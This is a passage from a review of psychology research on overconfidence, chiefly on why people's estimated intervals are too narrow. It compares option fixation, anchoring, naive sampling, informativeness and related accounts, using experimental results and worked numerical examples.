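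The true/false question may also change what people believe. Students who wrote explanations had to assume each answer was true, including the one they had just rejected. Inventing a reason for a wrong answer could make it seem more likely, even to someone who had already considered and rejected it for good reasons. That would lower normalised confidence and might explain why students in this condition were underconfident rather than well calibrated.

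Finally, the students themselves never became better calibrated. The researchers combined the ratings after the experiment and never asked students how sure they were of their choice once they had judged both answers. Sieck and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the improvement "external to the participant". An organisation could still use the method by collecting two ratings and doing the division, but the experiments do not show that people notice a neglected answer and become less sure.

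Sieck and colleagues proposed, but did not test, teaching the skill with scaffolding, in which a teacher gives strong support and gradually withdraws it. People would start by explaining and rating each answer and stating their confidence in their choice. The normalised figure would give them immediate feedback, without anyone having to know the right answer. Once their own confidence matched it, they would stop giving the separate ratings, and later stop writing the explanations.

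Neither experiment seems to have a published replication. Averages over many students can also hide how individuals reach their judgments. In *Hierarchical models of simple mechanisms underlying confidence in decision making*, Merkle, Smithson and Verkuilen (2011) fitted simple models of error and of confirmation bias to individual answers in a two-alternative experiment, and found shortcomings in the models that averaged data conceal. Option fixation might describe some people well and others hardly at all.

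### Considering what one does not know

Later experiments measured people's own confidence, without normalising it. In *Known Unknowns*, Walters, Fernbach and colleagues (2015) proposed that people become overconfident partly because they overlook missing information. On their account, a student who is sure of an answer about liability insurance may have overlooked something they don't know, such as whose property the policy covers, rather than overlooked the other answer.

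First, 134 students listed their thoughts while answering three two-alternative questions. They later rated how far each thought concerned something known or unknown, on a scale from 1 to 7. Two coders who did not know the hypothesis rated how strongly the thoughts supported the chosen answer. The coders' ratings averaged 5.3, where 4 was neutral, so the thoughts mostly favoured the chosen answer, which fits option fixation. But these ratings did not predict who was overconfident. The students' own ratings did, with each extra point towards "unknown" associated with 3.8 points less overconfidence. This does not show that thinking about unknowns reduces overconfidence, because people who are already unsure may mention more unknowns.

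The next two studies tested the effect directly by comparing two instructions. Some participants had to write down two reasons why an answer they had rejected might be right. Others had to write down two missing pieces of information that would help them choose. For a question about which of four cars has the largest engine, one such piece was whether a Lancer is a sedan or an SUV.

| Study and instruction | Confidence | Correct answers | Overconfidence |
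|---|---|---|---|
| Four answers, no instruction | 61.1% | 37.6% | 23.5 points |
| Four answers, reasons for a rejected answer | 61.4% | 44.2% | 17.2 |
| Four answers, missing information | 56.8% | 41.3% | 15.5 |
| Two answers, before giving reasons for the rejected answer | 68.0% | 63.5% | 4.5 |
| Two answers, after giving reasons | 66.0% | 62.6% | 3.4 |
| Two answers, before listing missing information | 67.8% | 62.3% | 5.5 |
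| Two answers, after listing missing information | 62.8% | 62.0% | 0.8 |

In the study with four answers, 254 participants each worked under one of the three conditions. In the study with two answers, 250 participants first answered ten questions in the usual way and then ten more with one of the instructions. The researchers drew those questions at random from a large pool, so a deliberate choice of tricky questions cannot explain the results.

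Giving reasons for a rejected answer did not change confidence in the first of these studies and lowered it by 2 points in the other. This is a problem for option fixation. If people are too sure because they have not thought about the other answer, making them think about it should noticeably reduce their confidence. Confidence did fall noticeably when Sieck and colleagues calculated it from two ratings, but it hardly fell when participants stated it themselves. The comparison is imperfect, because people who had to find reasons for the other answer did not rate it separately, and Sieck and colleagues argue that asking for reasons disrupts the search of memory.

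Listing missing information lowered confidence by about 4 points when questions had four possible answers and 5 points when they had two. It clearly lowered confidence more than giving reasons for the other answer did, but it did not clearly reduce overconfidence more. With two answers, overconfidence fell by 4.7 points in one group and 1.1 in the other, a difference that could be due to chance.

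Asking people to consider what they don't know might make everyone less confident, including people who are already well calibrated. Walters and colleagues therefore separated topics on which people were overconfident, such as the calories in foods, from topics on which they were calibrated or underconfident, such as the populations of American states. Listing missing information cut overconfidence from 15.3 to 6.8 points on the first group of topics and changed it by only 1.3 points on the second. The difference between the two effects just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = .063).

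The technique works only if people can recognise what they are missing. In an example from Walters and colleagues, an analyst judging whether Iraq had nuclear weapons would know that a bomb needs enriched uranium, and a prompt might remind the analyst that nobody had established whether Iraq had any. An analyst who had never heard of enriched uranium couldn't list it as a gap.

### Distorting evidence instead of ignoring it

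A favourite answer can gain too much support through neglect, but also through information distortion, in which people look at the evidence for both sides and read it as supporting their favourite. The argument recruitment model of Yates and colleagues proposes something similar. Other researchers tracked information distortion in entrepreneurs from South Korea and the United States who were deciding whether to invest in a new business.

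The entrepreneurs read an introduction to a venture, such as a laundry additive that removes the smell of sweat from sportswear. They then read, one at a time, four more pieces of information that the researchers had written and pretested to favour neither accepting nor rejecting the venture. After each piece, they rated how attractive it made the venture and how likely they were to commit to the venture.

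On average, the entrepreneurs rated the neutral information as favouring the decision they were already leaning towards, by 1.4 points out of a possible 4. Their confidence rose from 31 to 53 on a scale from 0 (no preference) to 100 (certainty). Those who distorted the information more also gained more confidence, and those who were more confident distorted the next piece more, so distortion and confidence could reinforce each other. The entrepreneurs' own sense of whether they had been biased was unrelated to how much they distorted the information.

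The analysis covered only 68 of the 99 people who finished the task, leaving out those who never had a preference, were certain from the start or found the venture unrealistic. In a later study, 142 business students decided whether to run a cereal advertisement whose health claim might be false. Distortion was again linked to rising confidence, with a modest correlation of 0.28. Neither decision had a right answer, so the studies show that confidence grew without good reason but cannot measure overconfidence against accuracy.

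They also showed people the evidence, so nobody could fail to retrieve it. On a general-knowledge question, people might both fail to retrieve evidence and interpret what they do retrieve as favouring their answer. For example, a student might recall little about collision insurance and read even that as support for liability. The ratings in Sieck and colleagues' first experiment are consistent with this. After students had rated one answer above 75%, they rated the other above 25% in 43% of cases if they had made no choice, but in only 23% if they had. Students who had picked an answer may have judged the rejected one more harshly, even when it was alone on the screen. But average normalised confidence was nearly the same in both groups, so any such harshness had little effect on it.

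## Does option fixation explain narrow intervals?

Sieck and colleagues never asked anyone for an interval, and no later study seems to have tested whether option fixation makes intervals too narrow. The evidence is therefore indirect, and most of it comes from experiments that other researchers designed to test other ideas.

### From a favourite answer to a favourite value

Someone asked for an 80% interval for life expectancy in Canada must come up with a number rather than choose between given answers. The first value that comes to mind, say 80 years, would have to serve as the more familiar answer. The person would then search memory for facts that support 80 and would tend not to recall facts that support 74 or 86.

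The formula that Sieck and colleagues use to combine separate ratings shows how this could narrow an interval. Suppose that a person would give these ratings if they considered each range of years on its own:

| Life expectancy | Rating on its own | Rating divided by the total of 160% |
|---|---|---|
| Below 75 | 10% | 6% |
| 75 to 78 | 25% | 16% |
| 78 to 81 | 80% | 50% |
| 81 to 84 | 40% | 25% |
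| Above 84 | 5% | 3% |

Someone who considers only the favourite range is 80% sure of it, so they give 78 to 81 as an 80% interval. After the correction, that range has only a 50% chance of containing the truth. An 80% interval would run from about 77 to 84, more than twice as wide.

The analogy with two-alternative questions is loose, though. The word "liability" brings particular facts to mind, but a number such as 80 brings few. A fact that supports 80 also supports 79 and 82 almost as well. Sieck and colleagues themselves say that when people construct an option instead of picking one from a list, concentrating on it lets them adjust it as they evaluate it. Someone who keeps adjusting a value is considering the values next to it, so fixation could at most explain why people neglect values farther away.

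### Searching other parts of memory

Soll and Klayman had already suggested a similar explanation for their own results, though they called it speculative. They proposed that each question starts its own search of memory, and that questions about the lower bound, the median and the upper bound lead people to different parts of it. In their example about life expectancy in Canada, a question about a value that is probably too low might remind someone of smoking or road accidents, and one about a value that is probably too high might remind them of public health care or a great-aunt who lived to 100. A request for a range starts only one search, so people who answer two or three questions draw on broader evidence and give wider intervals.

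This fits the 18-point rise in hit rates when Soll and Klayman asked for the two bounds separately. Option fixation fits it too, because a separate question about a low value could have the same effect on that value as independent assessment has on the neglected answer. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* compares the separate bounds to the finding that people answer probability questions more accurately when the question spells out more than the possibility of interest.

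However, in Sieck and colleagues' model, recalling more facts can also make people surer. The researchers use this to explain the dud-alternative effect, in which people are more confident in an answer when the question also lists two highly implausible ones. These answers supposedly prompt people to recall more about the subject. By the same reasoning, asking three questions about Canada instead of one could make people surer and their intervals narrower. Sieck and colleagues did not test their explanation of the dud-alternative effect, and the original experiments showed the effect on an arbitrary confidence scale, not on probabilities. Still, the model does not clearly predict whether separate questions should widen intervals.

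### Does naming both answers prevent a one-sided search?

Soll and Klayman think two-alternative questions keep people from searching on only one side. Both answers are in the question, so each prompts a search, and people should show little bias. Sieck and colleagues found signs of neglect on these same questions, so the two accounts seem to conflict.

Results from randomly drawn questions favour Soll and Klayman. If people routinely neglected one of two answers, they would be overconfident on these questions too, but Juslin and colleagues found that overconfidence averaged only 1 point. Half of Sieck and colleagues' questions, however, paired the right answer with the most tempting wrong one. A one-sided search causes the most overconfidence on such questions, because the answer that people neglect is often right.

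Both accounts could be partly right if naming an answer only partly protects it from neglect. People may think about the second answer more than they would if nobody had mentioned it, but less than when they have to rate it. Neglect would then be modest on two-alternative questions and much worse on interval questions, which name no answer. That matches the large difference in overconfidence between the formats, but it is not strong support, because a theory that allows any degree of protection would fit almost any difference.

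The extension to intervals also doesn't depend on the original theory. Even if random error explains everything that Sieck and colleagues found, a person who thinks only of facts that suggest an answer near 80 could still give too narrow an interval. Option fixation adds the idea of a favourite answer to Soll and Klayman's account. If this addition is right, asking people for their best guess before they give a range should strengthen the favourite and make the range narrower.

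### Writing down a best guess

Block and Harper (1991), in *Overconfidence in Estimation*, found the opposite. Their participants gave ranges for quantities such as the area of Singapore in square miles. Some wrote down a best guess for each quantity first. Others saw the best guesses that another participant had written, and in one experiment a group had to make a guess and keep it in mind without writing it. The table gives the hit rates for unfamiliar quantities:

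| Experiment and confidence level | No guess | Own guess, written | Own guess, kept in mind | Another person's guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2, 50% | 35% | 46% | | |
| Experiment 3, 50% | | 42% | | 27% |
| Experiment 4, 50% | 35% | 47% | | 33% |
| Experiment 5, 90% | 35% | 44% | 35% | |
| Experiment 6, 90% | 35% | 45% | | 31% |

Writing down a guess raised the hit rate by 9 to 12 points. In the two experiments with 90% ranges, the gain came from wider ranges, not better guesses. In the earlier experiments, neither the width nor the accuracy changed significantly, but small gains in both seem to have combined to raise the hit rate. People who wrote down no guess had the same hit rate whether they were asked for 50% or 90% ranges, another sign that the confidence level has little influence on the ranges people give.

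The results count against the simple version of option fixation, which predicts that writing down an estimate, such as 80 years, makes a person more attached to it. Soll and Klayman's three-fractile results also count against it, since asking for the median raised hit rates by 8 points.

Soll and Klayman's own account better explains the effect of the written guess, which could count as one more search of memory. But people who guessed in their heads should also have searched their memory, and their hit rate did not improve. Many of them may never have made a proper guess, since nobody could check.

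Block and Harper suspect that writing down a guess makes people notice how little they know. In their last experiment, some participants rated their ability to estimate each quantity from 1 (very poor) to 10 (very good). The average rating was 3.5 for people who had just written a guess, 4.3 for people without one and 5.1 for people who had seen someone else's. Seeing someone else's guess raised people's ratings but did not make their ranges more likely to contain the true value.

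The ratings are inconclusive because rating one's ability also affected the ranges. Among people who rated their ability, those who wrote a guess did not give wider ranges than those who didn't, and their hit rate was only 5 points higher. If writing a guess works by making people doubt themselves, asking them directly about their ability might have part of the same effect.

A defender of option fixation could reply that a favourite influences people most when they have not noticed that it is a guess, so writing it down would weaken its influence. That might be true, but the theory would then fit both a narrower and a wider interval after a best guess, and the experiments could no longer count for or against it.

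### Adjusting too little from a starting value

Block and Harper were testing an older explanation. In 1974 Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people estimate by anchoring and adjustment, starting from some value (the anchor) and not moving far enough from it. In the same year, Slovic, Kunreuther and White illustrated this with a person who has to give a 98% interval for the number of foreign cars imported into the United States in 1968. The person estimates about 9 million new cars from the size of the population, assumes 10% were foreign to get 900,000, and then adds and subtracts a few hundred thousand to make an interval.

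Anchoring and option fixation look much the same on an ordinary interval question, because in both a person thinks of a value and stays too close to it. In anchoring, the person stops moving away from the value too soon, whatever they know, whereas in option fixation they never recall the facts that would support a distant value. The two accounts therefore make different predictions in at least three cases.

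A starting value from an outside source can shift people's estimates. Tversky and Kahneman had people watch a wheel of fortune before estimating what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel had stopped at 10 and 45% when it had stopped at 65. Option fixation gives little reason for a random number to matter, since nobody would find it familiar as an answer. Other people's guesses had a similar effect in Block and Harper's experiments, where the guess people saw correlated with the centre of their own range at between 0.38 and 0.53. But their ranges did not miss the truth significantly more often than those of people who saw no guess, so an anchor moves an interval without necessarily making it more overconfident.

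The theories also differ when people judge a value that someone else supplied. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group for 10th and 90th fractiles, and the group's 80% intervals contained the truth 52% of the time. Tversky and Kahneman then gave the group's medians to other people and asked for the odds that each was too high. These people were underconfident: events they thought had a 34% chance happened 26% of the time. Anchoring can explain this result too, because people who start from even odds and adjust too little give probabilities too close to 50%. Option fixation doesn't obviously explain the underconfidence.

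Option fixation is a failure in searching memory, but people also gave overconfident intervals for Glaser and colleagues' artificial share-price charts, a task that requires no memory. Someone who starts from the latest price and adjusts too little would give intervals that are too narrow. People could also dwell on one reading of the chart, such as a trend that will continue, but they would then be misreading evidence they can see rather than failing to recall it. Option fixation can't fully explain narrow intervals unless it also covers tasks like this one.

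Anchoring also has trouble explaining the effect of writing down a best guess. If people always start from a best guess, writing it down should either change nothing or make their ranges narrower by making the anchor more prominent. Block and Harper concluded that anchoring happens but does not inevitably produce overconfidence.

They also found that people set their bounds by ratio. For unfamiliar quantities at the 90% level, the best guess averaged 2.2 times the lower bound, and the upper bound averaged 2.1 times the best guess. At these ratios, the range for foreign cars would run from about 400,000 to 1.9 million. Because the two ratios are so similar, people seem more likely to have used a rule of thumb for moving away from their guess than to have argued separately for a low and a high value, though the averages could hide many lopsided ranges.

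Anchoring and limited search may also be parts of one process. In *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, Zhu, Sundh and colleagues (2023) model people as thinking of one possible value after another, each likely to resemble the last. If someone thinks of five values, the second lowest and second highest bound a 60% interval. A person who thinks of 80, 81, 80, 79 and 82 for Canada would give a range of 80 to 81. If the values did not depend on each other, they might be 74, 80, 85, 78 and 83, giving a range of 78 to 83. In this model, people can neglect distant values without having a favourite or building a case for one. Separate questions could help by starting the chain of thoughts in different places.

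### Arguing against one's own estimate

If people give narrow intervals because they only build a case for their favourite answer, arguing against that answer should widen the intervals. The closest thing to a test of this is an experiment in Gomilsek, Hoffrage and Marewski (2024), *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, which tested whether people improve when they estimate twice. The 285 participants answered questions about animals, such as how long a red fox lives or how much a chimpanzee's brain weighs. For each question, they gave an estimate and a 90% interval, and later a second estimate with a new interval.

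In the second round, one group had to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was too high or too low, and then estimate again. Another group had to think of two similar animals that they knew well and work from those. A control group simply answered again. Half of each group could see their first estimates.

The intervals contained the truth about 30% to 35% of the time in every condition and both rounds. Among people who argued against their first estimate, the hit rate fell by 1.4 points if they could see that estimate and by 0.2 points if they could not. Among people who thought of similar animals, it rose by 1.7 and 0.9 points. The control groups changed by about as much, down 0.9 and up 1.9, so neither strategy had a clear effect. People suspected that their intervals were too narrow, estimating afterwards that 62% of them contained the truth.

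The result counts against both option fixation and Soll and Klayman's account, since each strategy should have brought new facts to mind, but it is not decisive. People gave a new best estimate before the new interval, so they could have replaced one favourite with another. The instructions also asked whether the first estimate was too high or too low, which directs the search to one side, even though an interval needs evidence on both sides.

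### An experiment that could decide

A better test would make people consider both sides and keep everything else the same. Participants could estimate life expectancy in 40 countries drawn at random. Everyone would write a best guess, because doing so can widen intervals by itself, and everyone would then answer the same single question for an 80% interval. Between the guess and the interval, each group would do a different task:

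| Task before the interval | Prediction from option fixation | Prediction from anchoring |
|---|---|---|
| None | Too narrow | Too narrow |
| Write two reasons why the best guess is about right | No wider, perhaps narrower | No change |
| Write a reason why the truth could be much lower, and one why it could be much higher | Wider | Little change |
| Write one value that is far too low and one that is far too high, without reasons | Little change | Wider, if people adjust inwards from these values |

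Participants should choose the extreme values themselves, because numbers from the experimenter would pull their estimates toward those numbers. The analysis should count hits and also compare interval widths with the size of people's errors, because thinking of reasons might improve their guesses too.

Soll and Klayman's account makes almost the same predictions as option fixation here. The clearest difference is that under option fixation, giving reasons for the best guess should narrow the interval by strengthening a favourite, whereas under Soll and Klayman's account the reasons only add evidence and should not narrow it. This difference may be hard to detect, since Koriat and colleagues found that supporting reasons had almost no effect on two-alternative questions.

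Wider intervals after writing reasons would not prove that people had neglected values far from their guess, because inventing a reason for a value could make it seem more likely. The researchers could check by asking participants to list their thoughts while they estimate a few other countries. If neglect is the cause, writing reasons should widen intervals most for people whose lists mostly support their own guess.

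The groups would need to be larger than Block and Harper's, which had between 19 and 40 people. In their fifth experiment, individual hit rates had a standard deviation of about 18 points. With that much variation, a researcher would need about 63 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 9-point difference, and about 200 per group to detect a 5-point difference.

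## What other explanations are there for narrow intervals?

In the option-fixation, one-sided search and anchoring accounts, intervals are narrow because people never seriously consider some values. Some researchers instead think people consider a fair sample of values, but the sample is too small. Others think people are as uncertain as they should be but don't know how to express it, or leave it out because a vague answer isn't useful. Several of these causes could operate at once, so evidence for one does not rule out the others.

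### Too few examples

Juslin, Winman and Hansson gave the fullest statement of the naïve sampling model in *The naïve intuitive statistician* (2007). In the earlier version that Hansson and colleagues describe, a person who does not know the population of Burma goes through three steps:

1. The person recalls a fact about Burma, such as that it is in Asia. This defines a group of similar cases.
2. The person recalls the populations of a few other Asian countries.
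3. The person reads the interval off these few figures. A 50% interval is the range that holds the middle half of them.

The only mistake is to assume that the populations of a few recalled countries are as spread out as those of the whole group. Suppose that the populations in the group lie evenly between 0 and 100 million, and a person recalls five at random. On average, the five values fall at about 17, 33, 50, 67 and 83 million, so the range from the lowest to the highest covers only two thirds of the scale. An 80% interval is narrower. By the rule that Hansson and colleagues use, it starts four tenths of the way from the lowest value to the second lowest, at 23 million, and ends at 77 million, so it contains the population of another country from the group only 53% of the time.

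With evenly spread values, this rule gives a simple formula. If c is the confidence level and n is the number of examples recalled, the hit rate is c × (n − 1)/(n + 1):

| Examples recalled | 50% interval | 80% interval | 90% interval | 100% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 40% | 45% | 50% |
| 5 | 33% | 53% | 60% | 67% |
| 7 | 38% | 60% | 68% | 75% |
| 19 | 45% | 72% | 81% | 90% |

The last column holds for any smooth distribution. If someone recalls three values and then learns a fourth, the fourth is equally likely to be the lowest, second lowest, second highest or highest, so it falls outside the range of the other three half of the time. When Hansson and colleagues simulated the model on a United Nations list of countries, 100% intervals based on three recalled countries contained about half of the true populations. For a normal curve and a sample of four, they calculated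 that the 50% interval would contain 39% of the population if the sample had the right centre. It contains only 34% on average, because the interval is usually off-centre as well as too narrow.

The model predicts roughly the right size of effect. Hit rates for 90% intervals are usually between 30% and 60%, and the formula gives 30% for two examples and 60% for five. For 80% intervals, it gives 40% for three examples and 57% for six. Soll and Klayman's students had hit rates of 39% when one question asked for both bounds and 57% when each bound had its own question, as if the second question had brought three more examples to mind.

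The same small samples bias people's judgments much less when they evaluate an interval that someone else supplies. If one of the four countries a person recalls has between 25 and 60 million inhabitants, the person gives that range a 25% chance. This estimate may be far off in a single case, but it is not consistently too high or too low.

Lindskog, Winman and Juslin (2013) provide more direct evidence from four experiments on how people estimate values from a distribution they have learned. Participants sometimes guessed values that they clearly knew, when asked, were the least likely. This could happen if they recalled a handful of values and one happened to be unusual, but not if they consulted an overall impression of the distribution. In all four experiments, computer models in which people drew a small sample when they heard the question, within the limits of short-term memory, fitted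 the data better than models in which people had stored a summary of everything they had seen.

The model fits the evidence on confidence levels less well. In the example above, it predicts that a 90% interval should be 1.8 times as wide as a 50% one. The students in Hansson and colleagues' study did give wider intervals at higher levels, but they answered at all three levels in turn. Block and Harper's participants each saw only one level, and their hit rate was 35% whether they were asked for 50% or 90% intervals.

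The model's prediction for experts is also unclear. Hansson and colleagues see support for the model in the finding that experts, who presumably have larger samples, are often better calibrated. But on questions about percentages, IT professionals and students each had almost the same hit rate on their own subject as on the other group's. Limited short-term memory could explain this, because an expert who knows a thousand cases can still hold only a few in mind at once. The model would then fit whether or not experts did better.

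Brown's participants had the historical data in front of them and didn't need to recall anything, but their intervals were still narrow and missed the true value far too often. Small samples could explain this only if people also based their answers on just a few of the figures on the page.

### Doubts that people don't know how to use

Someone who recalls too few examples may not realise how little they know. Soll and colleagues think that people often do realise it, but do not widen their distributions as a result. To test this, they needed to compare the spread of people's distributions with the spread of the real ones, and with the spread people should have given based on what they knew.

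They illustrate their measure with a judge who estimates the finishing time of a random runner in the 2016 Boston Marathon by dividing probability among five ranges. The judge gives the most probability, 38%, to five to six hours. The researchers add up the probabilities from the most likely range to the least, which gives 38% after one range and 63% after two. The faster the total climbs at the start, the more concentrated the distribution. Economists plot a similar running total, the Lorenz curve, to show wealth inequality, though they usually start with the poorest people.

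The Gini coefficient turns the judge's curve into a single number, which is higher for more concentrated distributions. If N is the number of ranges and J the area under the curve, with both axes running from 0 to 1, the coefficient is N/(N − 1) × (2J − 1). It is 0.395 for this judge and 0.689 for the real finishing times, which are much more concentrated because 57.6% of runners took between three and four hours.

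The judge is still badly overconfident, because the judge gives too much probability to the wrong ranges. Only 7.8% of runners finished in the range the judge rated most likely, and 36.5% finished in the top two. Keeping the judge's ranking but adding up the real percentages gives a coefficient of −0.121, which is negative because the ranges near the top of the judge's list were less common than those near the bottom. The judge's running totals exceed the real ones by an average of 26 percentage points, which is half the gap between 0.395 and −0.121.

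In their first experiment, 594 people recruited online estimated quantities such as the income of a random household in a random large American city. About half of them also learned the median, such as the median household income in Cleveland. The table gives the average Gini coefficients:

| | People's distributions | Real distributions | Needed for good calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the median | 0.437 | 0.403 | 0.212 |
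| With the median | 0.433 | 0.406 | 0.266 |
| Everyone | 0.435 | 0.404 | 0.238 |

People's distributions were slightly more concentrated than the real ones, and much more concentrated than their knowledge justified. On average, they were overconfident by about 10 points. Knowing the median made people more accurate, which cut their overconfidence from about 11 points to 8, but it did not change how widely they spread their probabilities. People who didn't know the median should have given wider distributions because they knew less.

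Soll and colleagues had predicted that people would adjust for their ignorance, but not enough, by giving distributions wider than the real ones. The results suggest instead that people made no adjustment at all.

The second experiment was designed to make people notice their ignorance. The 672 participants answered six questions of the same kind. Some were told the most common category for every city, some for no city, and some for only the first three or the last three. Losing a helpful hint halfway through should remind people how much harder the task is without it. But the participants who lost it spread their probabilities no more widely than the others. Overconfidence was about 11 points without the hint and 7 or 8 with it, again because the hint improved accuracy.

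The third experiment, with 960 people who had passed a short maths test, used only five categories for each question. Half of the participants estimated what percentage of, say, Atlanta's workers were in the most common category of commuting time, whichever category that was. The other half picked the category they thought most common and estimated the chance that a random worker was in it. The chance should be lower than the percentage, because the person may have picked the wrong category. The two groups gave almost the same answers:

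| | Average estimate | Correct figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people in the most common category | 42% | 41% |
| Chance that a random person is in the chosen category | 41% | 28% |

People therefore had a realistic idea of how concentrated the real distributions were, but they allowed too little for their own possible mistakes.

Some participants also rated how confident they were that they could identify the most common category. Among those who were "not at all confident", people who estimated the chance gave answers 14 points lower than people who estimated the percentage, as they should. But among those who were "extremely confident", people who estimated the chance gave answers 15 points higher, which is too high because even someone certain of the category should give the same figure for both.

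Soll and colleagues think that people roughly average their two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose a person thinks that the most common category holds 40% of workers, is 70% sure which category it is, and thinks that any other choice would hold 20%. The chance that a random worker is in the chosen category is 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 20%, or 34%, but averaging 70% and 40% gives 55%. A person who is only 20% sure should say 24% and would get 30% by averaging, which is a much smaller error.

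The researchers measured confidence in this experiment rather than manipulating it, so people who felt sure may also have differed in other ways, such as a preference for high numbers. But that preference should have raised both kinds of estimate, and the percentage estimates rose only slightly with confidence.

A bigger limitation is that this account needs a real distribution for people to copy, such as incomes in Cleveland, and a single quantity like the length of the Nile doesn't have one. People might use the distribution of long rivers in general, but the experiments do not test this. The overconfidence in these experiments was also much smaller than when people produce intervals, where it is often 40 points or more. Not knowing how to use one's doubts may explain some overconfidence in any format, but the rest must come from something specific to intervals.

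### Ranges that are worth giving

People may give narrow ranges because they are more useful. Someone asked how long a drive takes will say four to five hours rather than three hours to five days. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), Yaniv and Foster proposed that people trade accuracy against informativeness, with narrower ranges being more informative.

They first studied the people who receive estimates. In one case, respondents knew that the United Nations had 159 member countries in 1987 and had to choose the better of two estimates, 140 to 150 and 50 to 300. Ninety per cent preferred the first, although only the second contains 159. But people do not always prefer the narrower range. When the true answer was the year 1894, most preferred 1875 to 1925 over 1870 to 1890.

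In the model that Yaniv and Foster built on these choices, a miss counts for more if the range is narrow. The midpoints of the ranges 120 to 140 and 130 to 132 are about equally far from the true value of 159. But the error is about 1.5 times the width of the first range and 14 times the width of the second, so the second counts as much less accurate.

Speakers have a reason to give narrow intervals if listeners want informative answers. Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, asked three groups of 43 or 44 people the same 42 general-knowledge questions. The first group answered as if a friend had asked in casual conversation, choosing from scales marked in units such as centuries, decades or years. The second group gave 95% intervals, and the third gave a best guess plus or minus an expected error.

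| Request | Hit rate | Typical width |
|---|---|---|
| Casual answer on a chosen scale | 55% | 11.4 |
| 95% interval | 43% | 13.2 |
| Best guess, plus or minus an error | 45% | 12.9 |

The widths did not differ significantly. This is the best evidence for the informativeness account, because people who had to be right 95% of the time gave much the same ranges as people chatting to a friend. The first group's hit rate was higher mainly because its coarsest scale was a single interval that always contained the truth. Without the answers on that scale, the group's hit rate was 46%.

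The casual ranges still reflected how much people knew. If people had put all their best guesses on the finest scale, 5% would have been right, compared with 67% on the second coarsest. When people chose their own scales, the hit rates on those two were 56% and 51%, so they used coarser scales when they knew less. Yaniv and Foster therefore suggest reading an intuitive range as a prediction of how large the error will be, not as a range that almost certainly contains the truth.

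A properly calibrated range might be too wide to be useful in conversation. Yaniv and Foster calculated by what factor each person in the second group would have to widen their intervals to include 95% of the true values. The smallest factor was 5 and the median was 17. An estimate of 200 to 260 million for the population of the United States would become 80 to 380 million at a factor of 5, and would run from below zero to 740 million at a factor of 17. These factors are much larger than Soll and Klayman's results imply, because they depend on the worst errors instead of the average. In 5.5% of this group's answers, the error was more than ten times the width of the interval, so the interval would have to be at least 20 times as wide to include the true value.

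Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people often make this trade even when it leaves them less confident in an answer than their own standard requires, especially when they know little. Their respondents did this although they could give answers as coarse as they liked. Those who could say "don't know" sometimes did so to avoid the conflict, but someone who has to give a 90% interval doesn't have that option.

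The philosophers Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern argue that narrow intervals can be rational because people treat a request for a range as a request for a guess, and a good guess rules out many possible answers while keeping a good chance of being true. In their model, the value of a guess is its probability multiplied by J raised to the power r, where J is how much the person values information and r is the share of possible answers that the guess rules out.

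Suppose someone divides the possible populations of the United Kingdom into ten bands of 10 million, up to 100 million. They give 30% to the band from 60 to 70 million, 20% to each of the bands next to it, 10% to each of the next two and 5% to each of the two after that. With J set at 6, the ranges have these values:

| Range (millions) | Probability of containing the truth | Share of answers ruled out | Value |
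|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 70 | 30% | 90% | 1.50 |
| 50 to 80 | 70% | 70% | 2.45 |
| 40 to 90 | 90% | 50% | 2.20 |
| 30 to 100 | 100% | 30% | 1.71 |

This person's true 90% interval is 40 to 90 million, but the best guess is 50 to 80, which has only a 70% chance of being right. A J of 6 is not extreme, since someone needs about that much to name a single election candidate with a 45% chance of winning instead of two candidates with a combined chance of 80%. In Dorst and Mandelkern's simulations, perfectly calibrated people begin to look overconfident when J is 3 or 4.

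The argument also explains why people give wider intervals when they are asked for each bound separately. Someone asked for a value that the truth is 95% likely to exceed answers with a single number. 50 million is as complete an answer as 60 million, so they gain nothing by choosing the number closer to the centre.

The obvious reply is that the question named a confidence level. A person who gives a 90% interval has made a promise about probability, unlike someone who says "half past five" when a friend asks about dinner. An engineer who sets a safety margin from that interval will take the 90% literally. Dorst and Mandelkern answer that people ignore the unfamiliar wording and follow a habit that serves them well elsewhere. People are still making a mistake, even if this explains why. Dorst himself thinks calibration scores are a great guide to how wrong someone's past judgments were,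 but a poor guide to how rational they were.

Dorst and Mandelkern also object that most studies give people no good reason to report their true intervals. Paying for hits encourages enormous ranges, and paying for an overall hit rate of 90% lets people cheat. The interval score avoids both problems. If people paid by the interval score still gave ranges that were far too narrow, a wish to be informative could not be the main reason.

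Some overconfidence remains even when people gain nothing by being informative. Soll and colleagues asked for probabilities instead of ranges and paid bonuses under a rule that rewarded people for reporting what they believed. Their participants were still about 10 points too confident. People also overestimate how many of their own intervals contain the truth, although a high estimate is no more informative than a low one.

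Cevolani and Coraci, in *Overconfidence as Truth Approximation* (2025), defend narrow ranges in a different way. They borrow truthlikeness from the philosophy of science and measure it, in its simplest form, by how close the points in a range are to the truth on average. For example, American federal spending on education in 1987 was $22.5 billion. If possible values run from $1 billion to $100 billion, the false range of $18 to $20 billion has a truthlikeness of 0.96, and the true range of $20 to $40 billion has 0.92. About 80% of Yaniv and Foster's respondents had preferred the false range.

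But this theory predicts too much precision. In Cevolani and Coraci's simulations, the answer with the highest expected truthlikeness is always a single point, so a person who followed the theory would never give a range. They also define an interval's confidence level as the share of the scale it covers rather than the probability that it contains the truth. For a normal distribution with a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 1, they call the range from 21 to 40 a 20% interval, although it is almost certain to contain the truth. They have not yet tested the model on people.

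### Ways of being wrong that nobody thinks of

Moore (2022), in *Overprecision is a property of thinking systems*, proposes the more general explanation that people are too precise because they neglect all the ways they could be wrong, which may be too many for anyone to consider. The title extends the claim to anything that thinks.

Suppose five independent causes could each push a building's cost away from its estimate by a similar amount, and the errors follow a normal curve. If a surveyor allows correctly for all five, their 90% intervals will contain the final cost 90% of the time. If they think of only three, the intervals will contain it about 80% of the time, and if they think of only one, about 54%. Each forgotten cause narrows the interval, so these mistakes do not cancel out as they would if people imagined false causes as often as they forgot real ones.

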